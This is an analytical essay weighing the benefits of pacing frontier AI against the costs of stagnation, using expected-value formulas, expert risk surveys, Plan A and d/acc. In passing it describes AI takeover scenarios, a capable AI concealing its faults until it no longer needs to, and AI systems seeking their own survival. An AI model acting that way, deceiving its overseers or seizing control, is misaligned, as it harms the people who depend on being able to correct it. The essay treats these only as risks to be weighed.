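In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The idea can help accelerationists who fear stagnation, because a reckless year can cause a decade of delay. Suppose that going at full speed brings a 20 percent chance of an accident so frightening that governments ban new models for 20 years. The expected delay is four years. If pacing adds one year of delay but halves the chance of the ban, the expected delay falls to three years. With a 20-year ban, a year of pacing reduces the expected delay if it lowers the chance of the ban by more than five percentage points.

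OpenAI's pause after the July breach shows that accidents can stop development, even if only briefly. But a company that paces itself can't prevent an accident at a careless rival. And if pacing made governments more comfortable with stopping AI, it could make a long ban more likely.

*The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) presented the opposing view in TIME six days after Rao's essay. Kumar is the chief executive of Cognizant, a company that helps other businesses use new technology. Concern about stagnation is a reason to oppose pacing only if the resulting delay would be long or hard to end.

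It also matters how much the opponents of pacing expect from AI. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they want AI to go "fast", but that what they mean by this is "not all that fast", though still extremely fast by historical standards. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, as Cowen expects, a one-year delay leaves people about 0.5 percent poorer than they would have been. If AI's effect were larger, both the cost of waiting and the danger would be greater.

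### Using AI widely while holding back the frontier

Larsen and Dean's proposal would shift AI companies' computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to other research, including safety. In their example, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Customers get 2.7 times as much AI, but its abilities improve more slowly.

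That makes it an unusually good fit for the stagnation problem. People would immediately start using existing AI more widely, and the money companies earned from it would make a collapse in investment less likely. Companies would have to disclose how they use their computers, and an independent auditor would check. But the auditor might struggle to tell research from ordinary use, because a company can train new models on the work its existing models do for customers. Better algorithms would also let a company achieve more with its 15 percent.

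Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, found no great analysis of how much the world would lose if companies stopped training more capable models. To frame the question, Guthmann suggested imagining that anyone can download models as good as today's best, and that a team can adapt them each year using a hundredth of the computing power that trained them. In a discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one commenter predicted that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, growth would rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as people adapted AI to robotics and other uses.

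That is one person's forecast, and it is far more optimistic than the estimate that existing models might sustain 1 percent growth for another 10 to 77 years. Even 10 years is longer than most of the delays that advocates of pacing propose.

### Would specialized AI be enough?

Developers could also keep improving AI for particular sciences while holding back general systems. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, but biologists can now look up more than 200 million predicted shapes. AlphaFold doesn't plan or pursue goals of its own, so it can't try to take over.

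AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, and few sciences have a comparable collection of data. People also have to build each specialized system and decide which problem comes next, work that a general AI capable of doing research could do too.

On Jones's figures, keeping growth at 1 percent with a constant number of human researchers would require specialized AI to halve the share of research tasks done by people every 23 years. That share would fall to about 10 percent after 77 years and 1 percent after 153. By then the specialized systems together would do nearly all scientific work, which would make them transformative AI by any reasonable definition.

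Specialized AI could postpone stagnation for several decades, but it could end stagnation only if its coverage gradually became general. That might still be safer than building one system that can do everything, because people could test each tool separately and would control how the tools fit together. But competition would push companies to connect the tools to one another, because having a scientist approve every step is slow.

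A narrow system can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported reversing the goal of a program designed to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours the program proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Selective development would therefore have to restrict some narrow tools as well as general ones.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

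In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto with a proposal called *d/acc*. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralization and democracy. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks people should deliberately speed up the kinds that make attacks harder. His examples include air filters, early detection of epidemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

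Defensive technology would help even if growth stopped. If it cut the background risk from 0.1 percent a year to 0.05 percent, a stagnant civilization's chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years would rise from 37 percent to 61 percent. Defensive technology would also make waiting for safer AI less dangerous. Because people could protect themselves, they would have less reason to accept the world government that Thiel fears.

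The d/acc proposal depends on telling defensive technology from offensive technology, which is often hard. A program that finds flaws in software helps whichever side runs it first, attacker or defender. Defence also works best against known dangers. A superintelligence might find a weakness nobody had considered, or be given control by people who trust it. Although better protection lowers risk, it doesn't fix the shortage of researchers, so d/acc alone wouldn't end stagnation.

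Buterin recognised that defence might not be ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested making AI developers and users liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them each week, and the bodies couldn't approve one owner's chips without approving everyone's. This would give people more time to prepare defences in an emergency, but it would also shut down much of the AI that doctors and scientists were already using, which Larsen and Dean's cap would leave running.

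### Remedies without frontier AI

Other remedies for stagnation don't require more capable AI. One is to let researchers move to places where they can be more productive. In a 2023 study of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues estimated that helping top foreign students pay to study abroad could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42 percent. A gain that large across all research would sustain 1 percent growth for about 12 more years.

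Governments could also spend more on research. If doubling the money doubled the number of researchers, each doubling would sustain 1 percent growth for another 23 years. But the world already spends roughly 2 percent of its income on research, and with a constant population, sustaining that growth through funding alone would require 64 percent of income after about 115 years.

Support for families works more slowly. A child born in 2027 is unlikely to be doing research before about 2050. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion since 2006 trying to raise its birth rate, but the rate fell from about 1.1 children per woman to 0.7 in 2023. Cheaper housing and childcare may be worth having for other reasons. Even if birth rates returned to replacement level, the number of researchers would only hold steady, so growth would still decline, though more slowly.

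On these generous assumptions, immigration and funding together could delay stagnation by perhaps 35 years. That is longer than nearly any AI slowdown now being discussed, so adopting both policies could make a slowdown much less harmful. Neither policy makes AI safer by itself, and many of the extra researchers would probably take jobs in AI, where the pay is high. Governments that wanted to slow frontier AI development would have to direct much of the new money to other sciences or to AI safety.

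## The estimates that decide the question

Someone can be convinced that humanity needs advanced AI and still see little reason to get it ten years earlier. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, and most of the safety researchers among them chose "eventually, but not soon". (There were only about ten of them.)

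Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Toby Ord, explains why "needed" and "needed sooner" are different claims. Ord imagines all progress happening a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the much higher quality reached by the end. But if progress causes the end, for example by producing a weapon that kills everyone, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year and gain nothing in return.

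Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, and quality of life rises steadily from 1 today to 10 at the end. Moving progress forward by a year adds about 9 to total quality of life, summed over the years, if the end date is fixed, and subtracts 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. Stagnating at today's level for the whole period would subtract about 4,500. Avoiding stagnation can therefore be worth 500 times as much as moving progress forward by a year, which can even be harmful.

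Most forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive eventually. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. If AGI arrived in 2060 instead, the world would lose ten years of its benefits, a serious but limited loss. The delay would matter much more only if it changed whether people ever build advanced AI, or how safely they do it.

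### A simple comparison

Give a good future with AI a value of 1, a permanently stagnant world a value of *s*, and a catastrophe a value of 0. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is r₀ today, launching now is worth 1 − r₀. Waiting *T* years is worth

(1 − b)^T × [(1 − f)(1 − r_T) + f·s]

where *b* is the yearly background risk, *f* is the chance that the wait becomes a permanent freeze, and r_T is the AI risk after the wait.

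This example assumes a ten-year wait, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a stagnant world worth 0.1. If waiting cuts the AI risk from 20 percent to 10, launching now is worth 0.80 and waiting, with no chance of a freeze, is worth 0.89. Each percentage point of *f* lowers the value of waiting by about 0.008, so waiting is better while *f* is below about 11 percent. If waiting cuts the risk from 5 percent to 3, launching now is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth at most 0.96, so waiting is better only while *f* is below about 1 percent.

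Roughly, waiting is better when it cuts AI risk by more than the background risk that builds up during the wait plus the expected loss from a freeze. Ten years of background risk come to about one percentage point. That offsets only a tenth of the benefit if waiting cuts AI risk from 20 percent to 10, but half of it if waiting cuts the risk from 5 percent to 3.

These limits are higher if people might later lift the freeze and launch AI at the same reduced risk.

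| Chance of reversing the freeze | Limit on *f* if waiting cuts AI risk from 20% to 10% | Limit on *f* if it cuts AI risk from 5% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 23% | 2% |
| 90% | No limit | 12% |

A stagnant civilization has about a 90 percent chance of recovery if, in any given year, it is ten times as likely to restart growth as to go extinct.

The formula gives a good future the same value whether it starts in 2027 or 2037, which fits a longtermist view. People who count only their own lives and expect AI to end ageing should add their own chance of dying, about 2.5 percent a year, to the background risk. Launching now is then the better choice in both examples, even if a freeze is impossible.

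### AI risk today

No scientific method can determine the odds that AI will destroy humanity, as Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), so r₀ has to come from people's judgment. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked several versions of the question, each to different researchers, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent for each version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

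For one version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median risk estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The value of launching now falls in direct proportion to the risk, so someone with no idea which researcher to believe should use the mean. A delay that halves the risk removes about eight percentage points if the risk starts at 16.2 percent, but only 2.5 points if it starts at 5 percent.

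That survey is three years old, which is a long time in AI, but there are two from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers from 59 people at a conference on existential risk.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
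|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is slow until 2030 | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid until 2030 | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

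These figures measure different things. The institute's 10 percent includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, which overstates the risk of permanent loss because humanity would probably recover. But it leaves out cases where an AI takes control without killing many people, which understates that risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts don't say what period their estimates cover.

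One person's answer can change a lot depending on definitions. In a discussion of the safety leaders' survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, which makes the chance of extinction roughly 9 percent. For a longtermist who thinks AI rule would be worthless, r₀ is closer to 35 percent. For someone who mainly wants to stay alive, it is between the two, because Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people now living.

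The estimates also depend on who answers the surveys. Several commenters on the safety leaders' survey pointed out that people who think AI is harmless rarely attend conferences on existential risk. Field found a possible bias in the other direction, since the least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Field thinks this unfamiliarity affects how people judge the risk, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about AI safety. Only about one in ten of the experts Field contacted replied.

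Growiec and Prettner report individual estimates of AI risk from practically zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky). Group averages range from about 3 percentage points on Metaculus to 34 percent among the safety leaders. If the risk is at the low end of the group range, even a delay that eliminated it would be worthwhile only if a freeze were very unlikely. If it is at the high end, a delay could do a lot of good even if AI remained far from safe.

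### How much waiting would help

The AI risk after a wait, r_T, is harder to estimate than today's risk because it depends on research nobody has done yet. As a rough guide, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If we take those as r₀ and r_T, a ten-year wait would be better than not waiting as long as the chance of a freeze was below about 8 percent.

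That probably overstates what a delay would achieve. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, so people might not build dangerous systems until after 2100, and the forecast would miss the harm they cause. Progress could also be slow because the technology is difficult, rather than because governments hold it back. Still, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, and a deliberate slowdown would give society more time.

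Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is much more worried and expects much more from a delay. His team proposes Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China that would put off superintelligence until about 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that losing control of AI is more likely than not if companies keep racing, and that about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe would remain even under Plan A. If we treat these estimates as a fall in risk from 50 percent to 15 percent over ten years, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of a freeze is below about 46 percent.

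Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take far more than a few months, partly because a capable AI could hide its faults until it no longer needed to. He isn't sure even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. But if they first built trustworthy AI researchers and ran a billion of them at 100 times human speed, he finds it plausible that the work would take only a few years. His 15 percent therefore depends on AI doing much of the safety work, and a strict halt before such systems existed would achieve much less.

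A delay could also make AI more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides the danger into the hazard of each new step in capability and the hazard of living with existing systems. A pause stops the new steps but leaves people exposed to existing systems, and that exposure is part of *b*, the background risk in the formula. If existing AI raised *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, the limit on *f* would fall from about 11 percent to 10 percent in the first example, but from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent in the second.

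Computing power would also keep growing during a pause. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed, companies could have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power for the race that followed. Then r_T might be higher than r₀, which would make waiting the worse choice even with no chance of a freeze. Plan A would therefore have countries destroy the data centres they had built since the agreement began.

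We can at least calculate how much safety research would have to reduce AI risk to justify waiting. Suppose a ten-year wait has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. If AI risk starts at 20 percent, research has to bring it below about 15.5 percent, a cut of only about 2.5 percent of its level each year. If AI risk starts at 5 percent, waiting is the worse choice even if research removes the risk completely, because the risk of a permanent freeze and the background risk together exceed the entire AI risk.

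### The chance of a freeze

Forecasts of AI regulation bear on *f* only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both give a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That makes government intervention look likely, but restricting one release is very different from stopping the technology everywhere. Barnett's estimate of a 10 to 50 percent chance of a legal delay of more than ten years is more relevant, though it includes restrictions that eventually end.

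The forecast of an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100 limits the overall chance of a permanent freeze to roughly 20 percent, and that 20 percent also has to cover technical failure, war and disagreement about what counts as AGI. But *f* is the chance of a freeze *if* governments pause development, so it can be higher than the overall chance. Suppose a serious pause has a one-in-five chance of happening, and permanent freezes account for two of the 20 percentage points. Then *f* is 10 percent, just under the 11 percent that the first example allows and far above the 1 percent in the second.

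According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the greatest danger of going too slowly would probably be that the agreement falls apart. It cites as precedents New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years. China or the United States might also hide about 1.5 percent of its computing power from inspectors, enough to produce a dangerous military AI in somewhat more than a decade. If this is right, *f* is low, but *T* may be shorter than planned, which leaves less time to reduce the risk.

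The same essay warns that blocking too much technology could leave a civilization so pessimistic and distrustful that it almost never recovers. This general hostility to progress could outlast an agreement between two rivals, which can collapse quickly. An estimate of *f* therefore has to account for both how long governments would keep a ban and whether people would still want advanced AI when it ended. Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment, so Kokotajlo deliberately accepts some chance of a freeze.

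### The value of a stagnant world

The value of *s* depends more on ethics than on forecasts. A longtermist who compares life on Earth with a civilization spread across galaxies will put it at practically zero. If people would live about 1,400 years after a successful launch, as Bostrom assumes, *s* is about 0.03 for someone with 40 years left to live. The choice among these low values makes little difference, since reducing *s* from 0.1 to zero lowers the limit in the first example only from about 11 percent to 10.

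People who expect less from AI should use a much higher value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Judged by life expectancy alone, the slow world is worth 0.89 times as much as the rapid one. The experts also expect average life satisfaction worldwide to be about the same in either case, rising from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to between 5.5 and 5.6 in 2040.

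If *s* is 0.89, a permanent freeze is better than launching AI at a 20 percent risk, which is worth 0.80. In the first example, waiting is then no worse than launching now, however likely a freeze is. In the second, the chance of a freeze would have to exceed 13 percent, rather than about 1 percent, to make waiting worse.

Slow AI progress isn't stagnation, though, and centuries without growth would probably compare worse with rapid progress than slow progress does. The experts may also have underestimated the effects of AI in their rapid scenario, where systems match or beat the best people at physical and mental work. An accelerationist who expects such systems to end ageing will think a median gain of ten years is far too low. But anyone who accepts the ten-year estimate can't use the much longer lives in Bostrom's argument to claim that a freeze would be a disaster.

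### A future run by AI

The formula gives an AI takeover a value of zero, but some people think that AI successors could have worthwhile lives. If a future that AI controls has value *v*, launching now is worth 1 − r₀ + r₀·v, and a later AI catastrophe is worth *v* too. If *v* is 0.5, the limit on *f* falls from about 11 percent to 5 percent in the first example and almost to zero in the second. If *v* is 1, waiting is never better, because a takeover loses no value and waiting still adds background risk.

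Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible whoever experiences it, has no clear reason to set *v* much below 1. An AI that settled space in humanity's place might have goals that seem strange to us, but if it were conscious, it could get satisfaction from making paperclips, much as a person does from owning a luxury watch.

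A utilitarian could still prefer human control if aligned AI were more likely than unaligned AI to be conscious, or to fill the universe with conscious beings. Barnett finds both arguments weak. He responds to the first that companies would train both kinds of system on much the same human data, and that consciousness may not be rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. He responds to the second that few humans want to create as many happy beings as possible, and many want to leave nature as it is, so an AI with no attachment to nature might do more of what a utilitarian wants.

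Barnett quotes Christiano, who disagrees and thinks people are too quick to compare future AI to their children, when the companies they create are just as accurate a comparison. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximizing some version of profit, and it might contain nothing worth valuing. Barnett answers that even such a system might be conscious. That is possible, but consciousness alone wouldn't make *v* high, because conscious beings can suffer. If *v* were −0.5, the limit on *f* in the first example would rise to about 19 percent.

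A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies, more practically, that people who keep control can always create such AI systems later. If philosophers conclude in 2080 that machines would make better use of the galaxies, humanity can still hand the galaxies over, but an AI that has taken control is unlikely to hand them back. This is a good reason to wait while *v* is so uncertain. It is weaker if a freeze is likely, or if humans would keep the galaxies for themselves whatever the philosophers concluded.

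Barnett's argument also doesn't change the interests of people alive today. Someone killed by an AI in 2035 gains nothing from the happiness of later machines. Barnett accepts this and thinks human extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die. But Barnett rejects giving the human species a special value beyond that of its members, which could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Many people want humanity itself to continue, and they won't stop wanting this because a utilitarian calls it prejudice against machines.

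Even with no chance of a freeze, waiting loses if *v* is high enough. In the first example, where waiting removes ten percentage points of risk, *v* has to be above about 0.9. In the second, where it removes only two, about 0.5 is enough. Uncertainty about the value of an AI civilization can therefore easily defeat the case for delay in the second example, but in the first it would take near-certainty that such a civilization would be valuable.

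### What the comparison leaves out

The formula assumes that one decision-maker chooses when to launch. But if a country waits, a rival may launch first, at a risk the waiting country can't control. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. If one in five attempts at such an agreement succeeds, and a failed attempt changes nothing, trying is worth a fifth of the gain that the formula shows.

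Rivalry can also make speed dangerous in ways that r₀ doesn't include. Kokotajlo fears a world war because the balance of power would shift towards whichever country got superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese economy is nine times what it was, and Chinese leaders might go to war to prevent that. But a long wait leaves time for other wars, so it isn't obvious whether speeding up or waiting is more peaceful.

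Another simplification is to count every future with AI and no catastrophe as a complete success, worth 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimate that if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a world might be worth much less than 1, but not zero.

The formula also doesn't show who benefits. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent recently, while growth in developing economies stays close to 6 percent. On that forecast, people in poor countries would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but get less of the extra growth. Their health could still improve a great deal. The experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050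 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, and most deaths from these diseases occur in poorer countries.

Finally, some people think it is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on others without their consent, even when the expected benefits are larger. One extra percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million deaths in expectation, and hardly any of the people at risk have a say in what AI companies do. A consequentialist will answer that it is just as bad when patients die because AI came too late. On the earlier estimate, which assumed that AI would end all deaths, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. But if a death that people cause is five times as bad as one they fail to prevent, a reduction of about 0.16 percentage points is enough.
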